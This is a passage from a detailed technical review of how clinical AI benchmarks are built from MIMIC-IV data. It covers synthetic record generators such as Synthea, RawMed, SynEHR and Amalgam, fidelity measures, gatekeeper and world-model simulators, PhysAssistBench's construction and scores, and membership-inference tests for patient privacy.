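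Test builders could fix the most damaging difference without access to a hospital's server. They could add LOINC codes to the common laboratory tests and vital signs, keep the local codes beside them, and run the same questions on the versions with and without LOINC codes. If an agent scores much higher with the LOINC codes, many of its failures on the current version come from the conversion and would not carry over to a hospital that uses LOINC.

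## Generating synthetic records from MIMIC-IV data

A synthetic record describes a patient who does not exist, unlike a chart converted to FHIR, which still describes a real one. There are two main ways to make synthetic records. One is to use a program that follows written rules about how diseases develop and how doctors treat them, which requires no real charts. The other is to train a generator on real charts, such as those in MIMIC-IV, to produce new ones that resemble them.

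### Synthea's rules

Synthea, which supplied the patients for PatientFlowSynth, takes the first approach. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program starts from US census figures, creates people whose ages, sexes and races are realistic for a region, and simulates each of them from birth to death or the present day. Each disease has a module, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Some states add an entry to the chart, such as the start of a condition or an operation, while others make the person wait, for example until a certain age. When a state leads to several others, the program can pick one at random using fixed probabilities. Developers base the modules on published statistics and clinical guidelines.

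Synthea uses no real person's chart, so its patients carry no privacy risk, but their charts are too orderly. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) calculated four standard measures of care quality for 1.2 million Synthea residents of Massachusetts. No Synthea patient had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients in the state, and none with high blood pressure got it under control, compared with 74.5% of real patients. Chen and colleagues attribute these gaps to Synthea following guidelines, which describe ideal care, without modeling clinicians who depart from them. That explains the lack of complications better than the uncontrolled blood pressure. Contributors have added modules since 2019, so these gaps may have closed, but MITRE warns that rarer and more complex conditions may still have no module.

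Synthea's records are also too clean. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested language models on the medication lists of 200 Synthea patients, notes that real records contain transcription errors, missing fields and local codes that Synthea's lack. It therefore treats its scores as upper limits on how well the models would do on hospital data, although its strict scoring lowers them by counting a correct drug as a miss if the name is written differently. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) describes Synthea as valuable for testing data pipelines but not designed to measure how well a model copes when the patient population changes.

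### Learning from real charts

The second approach treats a chart much as a language model treats a sentence. The chart becomes a sequence of tokens in time order, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where each token stands for an event or a piece of one. The model learns the probability of each token given all the earlier ones, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chart:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

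In an invented example, 10% of charts start with a high potassium result, 40% of those continue with a repeat test, and 25% of those continue with insulin. The probability that a chart starts with all three is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%. During training, the model adjusts its probabilities to make the real charts as likely as possible. To create a synthetic chart, a program draws the first token at random from *p*(*x*₁), the second from *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁), and so on until it draws a token that marks the end. If training went well, about one synthetic chart in a hundred will start with those three events. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so one odd draw can make the rest of the chart unrealistic.

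PhysioNet's guidelines on derived data cover both a generator trained on MIMIC-IV and the synthetic records it produces. Researchers attack these generators to study whether the synthetic records can expose real patients.

### RawMed step by step

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Multi-Table Time Series EHR from Latent Space with Minimal Preprocessing*, introduced RawMed, which they trained separately on MIMIC-IV and on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays from many US hospitals. Earlier generators usually covered only variables that experts had chosen (fewer than 100 in three of the four that Cho and colleagues list), and often grouped the values into bands. RawMed keeps nearly all the columns of three MIMIC-IV tables (laboratory results, prescriptions and infusions) and the original values. If the 67-year-old had gone to intensive care, her chart would pass through these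 steps:

1. Each table row becomes a short text without the empty columns. Her potassium result would read "lab item Potassium value 5.9 uom mmol/L", where *uom* is the unit of measure.
2. An encoder network compresses the text, which can take up to 128 tokens, into four vectors (lists of numbers). It replaces each vector with the nearest of 1,024 standard vectors in a codebook, then finds the codebook entry nearest to the remaining difference. Two rounds for four vectors give eight codebook numbers.
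3. The time since admission becomes two digits, in units of ten minutes. If staff took her blood after 200 minutes, the digits are 2 and 0. The whole event is now ten tokens long.
4. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict each token from the earlier ones.
5. To create a patient, the program samples tokens one at a time from the 250 likeliest, allowing only digits where a time belongs and only codebook numbers elsewhere. A decoder network turns the codebook numbers back into text, and the program puts the text into tables.
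6. A final program repairs misspelled column names and discards any patient with an event it cannot repair or a value outside the range in the real data.

Cho and colleagues compared RawMed with a version of Llama 3.1 that they trained on the uncompressed text. For six hours of care, the longest MIMIC-IV charts took 11,200 tokens as text and 1,800 in RawMed's compressed form. RawMed also reproduced the timing of events more closely than the Llama model did. Without the second round of matching in step 2, the distribution of patients' weights was badly distorted.

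RawMed was trained on about 56,400 MIMIC-IV patients (90% of the 62,704 that Cho and colleagues selected, with the rest kept for testing), using only their first 12 hours of data. Its synthetic patients therefore have no later admissions. They also have no vital signs, diagnoses or notes. Cho and colleagues dropped the column that records when a result came back, so a synthetic potassium result might be timed at 14:20 with no record that it came back at 15:05. A benchmark that asks an agent to diagnose a patient would need much more of the patient's record.

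### Measuring the resemblance

Researchers use four kinds of measure to judge how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, a property they call fidelity.

The simplest measures compare one variable at a time. For numbers, Cho and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*ᵣ(*x*) − *F*ₛ(*x*)|

Here *F*ᵣ(*x*) is the share of real values at or below *x*, and *F*ₛ(*x*) is the share of synthetic ones. *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any value, so 0 is a perfect match. For example, if 80% of real potassium results are 4.5 or lower but 84% of synthetic ones are, the gap at 4.5 is 0.04. Categories such as drug names get a similar score between 0 and 1.

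A score for a whole column can be misleading because MIMIC-IV's laboratory table puts the results of hundreds of tests in one column. RawMed scored 0.01 on that column but averaged 0.06 when Cho and colleagues scored each test separately. For infusion rates, the same change raised the score from 0.04 to 0.13.

Pairwise measures compare how strongly two columns are related in the real and the synthetic data. For RawMed, the average difference was 0.04. But each laboratory test has its own row, so the measure relates a result to its unit or normal range and doesn't show whether a synthetic patient's potassium level fits her kidney function.

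To test how realistically events were ordered in time, Cho and colleagues compared the gaps between a patient's events and the number of events per patient. They also trained a small model to predict the next event, once on real charts and once on synthetic ones, and tested both versions on real charts. RawMed did well on these tests because it handles an event's time separately from the rest of the event. Without this separation, the score for gaps worsened from 0.01 to 0.51.

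The last measure is called "train on synthetic, test on real". Researchers train a prediction model on synthetic patients, test it on real ones, and compare it with the same kind of model trained on real patients. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of synthetic medical text, calls this the field's "most trustworthy yardstick", though few of the studies it covers used the method. Cho and colleagues gave their models six hours of data and had them predict 11 outcomes over the next six, such as whether the patient would receive heparin. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

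| Measure on MIMIC-IV | RawMed | Best possible, or score with real data |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns | 0.04 | 0 |
| Pairs of columns | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gaps between events | 0.01 | 0 |
| Events per patient | 0.02 | 0 |
| Predicting the next event (F1, higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 11 clinical predictions (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.90 |

These results are better than those of three older generators, which were not designed for data over time. The older generators scored between 0.43 and 0.76 on the gaps and at best 0.68 on the clinical predictions. RawMed also reproduces much of the untidiness that Synthea's records lack. For example, numerical values are missing from 11.1% of real laboratory rows and 9.5% of RawMed's.

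The results behind the 0.87 average are uneven. Models trained on synthetic data predicted the use of norepinephrine, a drug for dangerously low blood pressure, as well as models trained on real data, and both scored 0.96. For potassium chloride, which doctors give when potassium is low, the score fell from 0.80 with real data to 0.73 with synthetic data. The next-event score is also weak evidence, since even the model trained on real charts did poorly.

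### Other ways to represent a patient

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares RawMed with three other well-known sequence generators. The four generators differ mostly in how much of the chart they keep.

| Generator | How it represents a patient | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | Medical codes as text, which a pretrained language model learns to write | MIMIC-III |
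| HALO | A list of visits, each a long row of yes/no entries, one per code | MIMIC-III and private data |
| CEHR-GPT | One timeline of codes in date order | Private data |
| RawMed | One timeline of table rows, with values and times | MIMIC-IV and eICU |

A row of yes/no entries is compact and works well for diagnoses, but it loses the order of events within a visit. It also can't store a potassium of 5.9 unless the builder first converts the number to a category such as "high".

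To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real records in many small steps, and the model learns to undo each step. To create a synthetic record, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, usually generating the whole record at once. This suits tables of numbers but makes long histories of irregular visits harder to generate. EHRPD, a diffusion model, addresses this by generating one visit at a time, along with the interval before it.

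### SynEHR

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SynEHR*, also generate one visit at a time, but with a language model. They fine-tuned three small open models to write a patient's next visit from the earlier ones, as lists of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. They then added one module that summarises the irregular intervals between visits and another that learns which kinds of entry go together for a given patient. They model the intervals because the care given at a visit varies with the time since the last one. Among MIMIC-IV patients with cancer, visits within a week of the last one involved acute-care drugs, visits after 8 to 90 days involved chemotherapy, and later visits mostly involved long-term drugs and monitoring.

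The MIMIC-IV training data covered 56,028 patients with at least three visits each, so the 67-year-old's two admissions alone would not qualify her. SynEHR's charts list laboratory tests by code, so a chart could show that she had a potassium test but not that the result was 5.9.

Li and colleagues compared SynEHR with 14 other systems. The first two scores below compare distributions, with 0 being a perfect match. The third, perplexity, measures how uncertain a model is about the diagnoses at the next visit. A perplexity of 17 is like choosing among 17 equally likely options.

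| Generator | How common each diagnosis is | Time between visits | Perplexity for next visit's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynEHR (Llama 3.1 version) | 0.026 | 0.031 | 17.1 |
| EHR2Path (language model) | 0.039 | 0.056 | 17.2 |
| EHRPD (diffusion) | 0.051 | 0.146 | 18.2 |
| MedDiff (diffusion) | 0.014 | 0.036 | 703.5 |
| PromptEHR | 0.104 | 0.133 | 80.9 |
| HALO | 0.425 | 0.268 | 99.2 |

MedDiff reproduces how common each diagnosis is better than any other system, including SynEHR, yet it is among the worst at predicting a particular patient's next diagnosis. A generator can therefore match a population's diagnosis rates while getting individual patients' histories wrong.

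However, the perplexities are only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues explain how they calculated perplexity for language models but not for diffusion models, which don't naturally assign a probability to each code. A language model may also split a code into several tokens, and its perplexity would be lower if some of them were easy to guess. The gap between SynEHR and EHR2Path is also very small.

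Li and colleagues also trained risk models on the synthetic data and tested them on real patients. SynEHR averaged 0.822 for predicting respiratory failure, shock and death, and EHR2Path averaged 0.813. This comparison is limited as evidence about MIMIC-IV. It includes no model trained on real data, so it can't show how much performance is lost by training on synthetic data. It also doesn't name the dataset, which is almost certainly MIMIC-III, because averaging the three SynEHR versions gives exactly the figures that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for MIMIC-III, where they had only 1,795 patients.

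### Amalgam, a hybrid

*Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, March 2026) combines a statistical model with a language model. The statistical model learns how a few facts about each patient, such as age, sex and admission time, vary together, with added noise that limits the influence of any one person. It then generates a set of these facts for a synthetic patient. A program finds the real patients who share the most of those facts, giving rare facts extra weight, and puts their records in a prompt. Qwen3 8B, a small open language model, writes the new record from the facts and the examples. The noise protects only the statistics, not the real records in the prompt.

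Kapenekakis and colleagues tested Amalgam on four datasets, one of which consisted of MIMIC-IV's patients, admissions and transfers. Averaged over all four, its match on single columns was 91%, compared with 92% for MARE, a purely statistical method. It did clearly worse on pairs of columns, scoring 0.40 to MARE's 0.60, where 1 is perfect. It did better when a language model rated realism from 1 to 5, averaging 3.8 to MARE's 3.3. Real records scored 4.4 (the abstract gives 4.7).

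Those averages are weak evidence about medical records, because two of the datasets cover student loans and household spending. A bigger weakness is that Qwen3 8B both wrote the records and rated their realism, and a model may well favor charts that look like its own writing. The prompt also instructs the model to make sure the key events "make sense" and to adjust any value that would make the patient unrealistic. That is sensible for a demonstration, but it removes the kind of untidiness that test builders want from MIMIC-IV.

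Amalgam is also slow. It took almost eight and a half hours to generate 2,000 synthetic MIMIC-IV patients, while MARE produced a full-sized dataset of about 180,000 patients in three seconds.

### What good averages hide

Synthetic records can match the real distribution of every variable and still describe impossible patients. For example, if someone shuffled each column of a table of real patients separately, every column would keep its distribution, but each record would combine one patient's age with another's sex and a third's diagnosis, and some men would be recorded as pregnant.

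Measures of pairs of values would catch a contradictory combination only within one table. Potassium chloride is dangerous for a patient whose potassium is 5.9, but the potassium result is in the laboratory table and the drug is in the prescriptions table. RawMed's weaker score on predicting potassium chloride may mean that it reproduces this link imperfectly. Real charts also contain contradictions, but unlike a generator's, they come from mistakes in care or record-keeping that an agent on a ward would have to handle.

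Small error rates also add up over a long chart. RawMed's final checks rejected 0.79% of events on MIMIC-IV, but the average chart has 109 events, and one bad event is enough to reject the patient. If errors fell at random, about 42% of charts would have none (0.9921 to the power of 109). In practice, 45% of the generated patients passed, and Cho and colleagues discarded the rest.

On the same assumption, a chart with 50 events would pass about two times in three, and one with 200 events only one time in five. The checks would therefore remove many of the sickest patients, who have the longest charts. RawMed's close match on events per patient suggests that fewer of these patients were lost, unless Cho and colleagues measured the match before discarding anyone. The checks also examine one value at a time. They would remove a potassium result of 59 if no real result was that high, but they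 would not catch potassium chloride given after a result of 5.9.

Rare cases can disappear from the synthetic records without affecting the scores much. If 60 of RawMed's 56,400 training patients had some disease and the generator never produced it, its frequency would fall from 0.1% to zero, which would hardly change an average. Sampling only from the 250 most likely tokens increases the risk of such omissions. The survey of synthetic medical text reports that language models have the fewest training examples of rare conditions and tend to stereotype them or leave them out.

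The measures often exclude rare items. When Cho and colleagues compared each test separately, they left out any that made up less than 0.1% of the records. Their reason was that some tests occur only once or twice in 3.8 million rows, but the threshold would also exclude a test with 3,000 results. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) criticizes the similar practice of dropping rare codes, because those codes distinguish one type of patient from another.

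### Training sets and test sets

How much contradictory records matter depends on what the records are for. If 5% of a generator's patients are contradictory, a model trained on 50,000 patients still gets 47,500 sound examples and will probably learn the main patterns. Training on synthetic data and testing on real data measures this directly, and RawMed's small loss, from 0.90 to 0.87, is encouraging.

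In a test of 400 cases, the same 5% means 20 patients for whom no answer is right, enough to shift a score by five points. That is about the spread among the five leading models on PhysAssistBench's English version. The absence of rare diseases also does more harm in a test than in a training set. A developer can add real examples to a training set, but a test without rare diseases won't show that a model would miss them on a ward.

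A generated test case also has no independent diagnosis to check against. In a replayed admission, the diagnosis comes from doctors who examined the patient. If a generator writes both the findings and the diagnosis, they may not match, so Synthetic Hospital sets the diagnoses first.

One possible remedy is to ask the generator for particular kinds of patient. Cho and colleagues gave RawMed an age, a sex and an admission type to start from, and a classifier could identify the admission type from the resulting MIMIC-IV charts almost as well as from real ones. It could identify sex perfectly, because the normal ranges in the laboratory table differ between men and women. For eICU they used diagnoses, but evaluated only four broad groups, such as heart and lung conditions. No one has yet tested whether a generator can produce a convincing patient with a rare disease on request.

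For now, a test builder who uses a generator needs clinicians to read every case, check that the findings support the reference answer, and write the rare cases themselves. That is feasible for a few hundred patients but would be very expensive for the 10,000 in Schwethelm and colleagues' benchmark.

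## Turning a stored record into an interactive case

A test patient's chart, whether real or generated, contains only what somebody recorded. An agent investigating why the 67-year-old's potassium is 5.9 might ask whether she uses a salt substitute, since many contain potassium chloride. If no doctor asked her that in 2015, or nobody wrote down her reply, the chart does not contain the answer. It also has no blood lactate result if nobody ordered the test, although a high lactate can be a sign that part of the bowel has lost its blood supply.

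Treatment is harder to simulate, because the chart records only how she responded to the care she received. If the agent withholds insulin that her doctors gave, the chart can't show how her potassium would have changed. Benchmarks that end at the diagnosis avoid this problem. *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing it with a digital hospital, in which one program would track beds, staff and equipment and another would work out how the patient's disease responds to the AI's decisions.

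### Replay, gatekeepers and world models

The most cautious way to handle a request is replay, as in MIMIC-CDM. The agent receives either the stored result or a message that there is none. Every value it sees is real, but it can pick up clues about the doctors' thinking from which results exist. If lactate is unavailable, the agent can infer that the doctors weren't worried about the patient's bowel. If an unusual scan is available, the agent can guess what they suspected.

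*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnoses. In pilot studies, doctors and models often asked for details that the articles lacked. Replying "Not Available" revealed which lines of inquiry were off the expected path and discouraged reasonable alternatives.

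The team therefore gave the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, to a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), which they call the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper releases a finding only when it gets a specific question or test order, and turns down vague requests. When the article has no answer, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case, without any label showing that it was invented.

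A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. The reviewers checked for leaks and for information the agent hadn't requested, but not whether an invented result was likely in that patient. Some of the 508 replies came straight from the articles, so were not invented.

SDBench also assigns a cost to each test and visit. A group of American and British doctors diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963, while OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% correctly at $7,850. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, so neither accuracy figure is a good predictor of performance on ordinary admissions like those in MIMIC-IV.

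Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a model on MIMIC-IV to produce the results instead. They call it a world model and named it DiagGym. It writes the result of the next examination from what has happened so far:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ, *B*)

Here *a*ₜ₊₁ is the examination the agent requests, *E*ₜ is the list of earlier examinations with their results, *B* is the patient's background, and *e*ₜ₊₁ is the result that the model Φ generates. The background includes the complaint, the history and the final diagnosis. Training maximized the probability that Φ assigns to each real result given the real results before it. If Φ has already generated a potassium of 5.9 for a patient, that value is part of *E*ₜ when the agent asks about her kidney function, so the two results should be consistent.

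Qiu and colleagues tested DiagGym on 863 MIMIC-IV patients, each with a different disease, and 35,548 examination results. GPT-4o judged DiagGym's generated results free of contradictions for 96.9% of patients, compared with 88.8% for a DeepSeek-v3 model given only a prompt. DiagGym's numerical results were also much closer to the real distribution (a distance of 0.128 against 1.336, where 0 is a perfect match), though slightly less varied than real results. Zhu and colleagues later found that DiagGym's laboratory results kept far more of the diagnostic information in real results than prompted gatekeepers' results did.

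DiagGym could learn only from examinations that doctors chose to order, and doctors tend to order a lactate for patients who look seriously ill. A model trained on those results will probably predict too high a lactate for a patient whose doctors saw no need for the test. The comparison with real distributions can't detect this error, because Qiu and colleagues included only patients who had actually had each test. A simulator is meant to supply results for tests a patient never had, and there are no real results to check those against.

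Qiu and colleagues built DiagGym mainly to train a diagnostic agent, DiagAgent, which was rewarded for correct diagnoses, relevant tests and short investigations. On MIMIC-IV cases inside the simulator, its accuracy was 11.2% higher than the next best model's. An agent can learn the quirks of the simulator it trains in, but DiagAgent also led by 8.9% on single decisions from real records, so most of the gain is probably genuine. DiagGym's weights are public, which seems at odds with PhysioNet's guideline that developers share models trained on MIMIC-IV through PhysioNet.

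The table shows what each design would return for the 67-year-old, assuming that nobody measured her lactate or asked about salt substitutes.

| Request | In her chart? | Replay | Gatekeeper | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium on arrival | Yes, 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | A generated value, perhaps 5.4 |
| When the pain began | Yes, in the discharge summary | The note's wording | An answer taken from the note | Outside its scope |
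| Blood lactate | No | Not available | An invented value that fits the diagnosis | A predicted value |
| Whether she uses a salt substitute | No | No answer | An invented answer | Outside its scope |
| Whether she lives alone | Removed during de-identification | No answer | An invented answer | Outside its scope |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. In Qiu and colleagues' setup, the world model generates every result, including those already on file, so the agent may never see the patient's real potassium level. A builder could avoid this by replaying recorded results and using the model only to generate missing ones.

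### How PhysAssistBench builds a case

PhysAssistBench (Du et al., June 2026) combines a replay of the chart with fixed patient replies that a language model wrote in advance.

A program starts with the raw MIMIC-IV tables, drops patients with very small files, and checks whether the remaining patients have enough data for one of four scenarios: diagnosis, medication safety, response to treatment and discharge planning. Discharge planning, for example, requires at least three active prescriptions and a discharge summary. Response to treatment requires at least two dated results for a marker of infection. Between 1,313 and 1,894 patients qualified for each scenario. This step doesn't use a language model, so a patient can't qualify because of hallucinated evidence.

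Next, a program condenses the admission into a text summary that lists everything a query could retrieve, and a language model plans four linked turns. The first always looks up a single fact, and the last may have the AI place an order. An item with only one recorded value can support only a lookup, so if the hospital measured the 67-year-old's potassium once, the plan can't include a question about its trend. At most one turn in a session can involve the patient.

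Another model plays the patient. It receives data from the same admission and a personality, which sets how well the patient understands medical terms, how anxious she is and how reliably she takes her tablets. Its instructions forbid it to invent symptoms or drugs. Some patients conceal something important, such as having stopped a blood thinner, until the AI under test asks about that drug by name. The pipeline stores the replies, and the AI retrieves them with tools for symptoms, medication, social history, daily functioning and pain.

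For the 67-year-old, the reply about her pain could come from the discharge summary. So could a reply about whether she takes her tablets, but only if a doctor noted it. The social history tool is the hardest to justify because MIMIC-IV's makers deleted social histories to protect patients. Unless her notes mention her home life elsewhere, the reply has to be vague or made up.

A model also writes the doctor's questions. It first writes each one in full, then shortens most of the later ones as a busy doctor might, so that "What's the latest creatinine?" becomes "Creatinine?" (a blood test of kidney function). Du and colleagues kept both versions for comparison and found that shortening lowered scores by 2.2 to 5.3 points on average, depending on the kind of shortening. The drop was largest when a question used a phrase like "given all this" to refer to the whole conversation.

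A planning model chooses queries in FHIR format, software runs them on the patient's real data, and another model writes the reference answers from the results. The tools can also search discharge summaries and radiology reports, which Bennett and colleagues' FHIR version of MIMIC-IV leaves out.

Three quality gates check each turn:

- The first checks that the planned queries suit the question and are complete. About 12% of turns failed it for good.
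- The second checks that the queries returned some data. About 5% failed.
- At the third, a language model checks the reference answer for invented values, contradictions and dangerous advice. About 10% failed.

The pipeline retries a failed turn up to three times, and if it still fails, moves on to another patient. It tried about 2.5 patients per finished session. The third gate is a limited check because the checking model receives only the first 800 characters of each query's results. In FHIR's wordy format, that may be one or two laboratory values, too few to check an answer about a trend.

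### What the human reviewers checked

People reviewed all 324 sessions (1,296 turns) of the finished benchmark, which is more human review than most synthetic benchmarks get, but the reviewers' expertise was uneven. One doctor with 15 years of experience read a quarter of the sessions for medical plausibility and approved 95% of them. The team turned her objections into new instructions for the pipeline and regenerated the sessions she had rejected. Eight volunteers with a background in clinical AI and language research then checked every turn. They revised 8% of the scoring criteria and corrected reference queries and the labels for how each question was shortened.

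The doctor and the volunteers also rated every session from 1 to 5. The average was 4.37, and no session scored below 3.5. The questions averaged 4.03 for realism, and the four turns averaged 4.71 for how well they formed a sensible workflow. Questions about discharge planning were the least convincing, at 3.70. In the lowest-rated session, a doctor asks for the management plan for catheter infections "in patients receiving immunosuppressive drugs", which sounds more like an exam question than something a doctor would ask on a ward.

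Reviewers judged whether a doctor would ask the question, but not whether a patient would give that answer, and the three items the volunteers checked did not include the patient's replies. These replies, which a language model made up, therefore got less human scrutiny than the material from a real hospital.

Some errors also got through. In the session printed in the paper, about a patient with HIV, diabetes and kidney disease, the AI retrieves a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, which is normal under the scoring criteria. Two turns later, the doctor cuts the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because the patient's estimated filtration rate is 35. Doctors calculate that rate from creatinine, age and sex. By the current standard formula, a creatinine of 1.2 gives about 43 even for a woman of 89, and more for anyone younger, so the two figures can't come from the same blood sample. Doctors are much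 more cautious with metformin at a rate of 35 than when the kidneys work normally.

### How the models scored

A judge model marks each answer against several yes-or-no criteria. In the table, a turn passes if the answer meets at least 60% of them, and a session passes only if all four turns do.

| Model | Turns passed, English | Sessions passed, English | Sessions passed, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
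| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5 | 67.6% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.4% | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.9% | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

At a stricter threshold of 75%, Claude Opus 4.7 still did best but passed only 8.0% of the English sessions and 9.0% of the Mandarin ones. Du and colleagues conclude that keeping up quality over a whole session is a separate ability from answering single turns well. The figures give this little support, because a model with an independent 67.7% chance of passing each turn would pass four in a row about 21% of the time (0.677 to the fourth power), which is close to Claude's 23.5%. They did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the pass rates probably understate how well the best current AI would do.

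All fourteen models scored lower on turns that involved questioning the patient (29% to 51%) than on turns that needed only the record (59% to 78%), with an average drop of 26.4 points. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of drawing out information through natural conversation.

That explanation is doubtful, because the benchmark contains no natural conversation with the patient. The AI calls a tool, sometimes with the name of a drug, and receives a fixed paragraph, so it can't lose points by phrasing a question badly or upsetting the patient. The comparison is also uneven, because the turns that use only the record include all the opening lookups. Across models, lookups averaged 82.6%, while turns that combine several sources averaged 47.5%, even though many of those turns don't involve the patient.

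The session with the creatinine error suggests another cause of the drop. The doctor asks whether metformin is still appropriate given the creatinine result. To score well, the AI has to think to ask the patient, who says they stopped taking it weeks ago because of nausea. An AI that answered only the kidney question would miss at least two of the four criteria. Checking whether a patient takes a drug before adjusting its dose is a good habit, so the drop probably reflects a useful skill, though one closer to knowing when to ask than to communicating well.

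The same turn depends heavily on the simulated reply. Du and colleagues describe the replies as grounded in the discharge notes, but the patient model also receives a setting for how reliably the patient takes medication, and "poor" includes having stopped some drugs. If the real patient's notes never mention stopping metformin, the most important fact in the session is fictional, and the case is no longer a record of what happened to someone. This wouldn't make the test unfair, since every model gets the same reply.

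### When a different model plays the patient

Some other benchmarks use a simulator to generate the patient's replies live, which lets the AI ask anything but makes its score depend partly on the simulator. *PULSE-CARE*, a 2026 audit by Srimonti Dutta and colleagues, found that the scores of clinical agents change substantially when a different simulator plays the patient. Zhu and colleagues describe this result and conclude that such scores hold only for the simulator that produced them.

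Two other studies found more stable results when the simulated patient changed, though they measured different things. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) tested how well models refer outpatients. Three doctors first played the patients, and of the models tried in that role, GPT-4o behaved most like them. When DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the patient, the tested models' accuracy followed much the same pattern over the conversation. *KlinikeBench* (2026) found that switching the simulated patient changed the models' scores but mostly not their ranking.

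These findings are compatible, because a simulated patient who volunteers more information may raise every model's score without changing their ranking. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, cites evidence that over-cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's scores. A simulated benchmark is therefore more reliable for a developer choosing between two models than for a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be right.

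*KlinikeBench* also points out that experiments of this kind are difficult because changing the patient means running new conversations, and a model's score varies between runs even with the same patient. Its rankings came from 50 tasks, so a model that passed half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A convincing test would run each simulator several times and compare the score differences between simulators with those between runs of the same simulator.

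PhysAssistBench's frozen replies remove the variation between runs but not the dependence on the simulator. Replies written by a different model might have led to different scores, and Du and colleagues didn't test this. The test would take fairly little work, because they could keep the same charts and questions, regenerate the replies for one turn per session, and adjust that turn's scoring criteria.

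Simulated patients that draw on real charts can also be hard to check. *PatientSim* (2025), which pairs MIMIC profiles with personas, is modeled on the trained actors who play patients for medical students. Like those actors, the language model has a script and improvises the rest. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, checks its simulated patient's replies against the case record. A reply counts as correct if it includes something the record covers and nothing that contradicts it. Invented details that the record doesn't mention don't count against a reply, so a simulated patient could make up that it uses a salt substitute and still score as accurate.

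### Patients with no record behind them

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, avoid real charts altogether. They start from a disease and build the patient in four stages:

1. A language model turns medical reference material on the disease into a standard outline.
2. A program draws the patient's characteristics, such as age, sex, income and habits, at random according to how common they are, and rejects impossible combinations.
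3. A language model writes how the symptoms began and developed in a person with those characteristics.
4. A language model writes the examination and test results, as specific numbers where possible.

Fixed rules check each stage for problems such as values outside the physiological range or events in the wrong order, and a language model looks for subtler contradictions. If a section fails, the system regenerates it. Lai and colleagues produced 60,000 records covering 98 diseases this way.

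The system then uses the finished record to simulate a patient who can talk. It splits the record into single facts and keeps a log of the conversation. Before the patient replies, a checking model compares the draft reply with every fact and the log. If the draft contradicts anything, the system rejects it and writes another. If the draft adds something new that is consistent with the facts and the log, the patient gives the reply and the system stores the new fact. So a patient who mentions a salt substitute in her third answer will still be using one in her tenth.

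This approach would also be useful for patients who have a real record. When a tested model asks a question that the record doesn't answer, it invents an answer once and reuses it. A log of the invented answers would let reviewers see which facts came from the hospital. Unlike PhysAssistBench's stored replies, the invented facts would differ between tested models, because each model would ask different questions.

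No patient's chart goes into Patient-Zero, so it can't reveal anyone in MIMIC-IV. Its weakness is realism. Lai and colleagues count completeness as a sign of quality, and on their automatic measure real MIMIC-IV records scored only 45.4, while records from a competing generator built on Llama 3 scored 97.0. A complete record may well be better for teaching a medical student, but a generator whose records score twice as high as real ones is the wrong source of patients for testing whether an agent can cope with a hospital's charts.

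## Testing whether synthetic records expose real patients

Unlike Patient-Zero, a generator such as RawMed learns from real patients' charts. It can retain details of individual training records (memorisation) and repeat them in its output. If the 67-year-old's chart was in the training data, one of the supposedly fictional patients could have her details.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of privacy experts to vote on statements about measuring these risks in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*. After three rounds, the panel agreed on ten of the final eleven statements. The framework distinguishes three things an attacker might learn.

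| Disclosure | What the attacker learns | For the 67-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A person's record was in the training data | The hospital treated her |
| Attribute | A sensitive fact, inferred from facts already known | Her age and admission dates lead to a diagnosis she keeps private |
| Identity | Which record belongs to a named person | A synthetic chart is recognisably hers |

To test for membership disclosure, a tester mixes records used to train the generator with records that were not, then checks whether an attack can tell them apart. One attack that needs little compute measures the distance from each record to the nearest synthetic one and guesses "member" when the distance is small. A more compute-intensive attack trains many copies of the generator, called shadow models, with and without particular records, then trains a classifier to recognise the difference.

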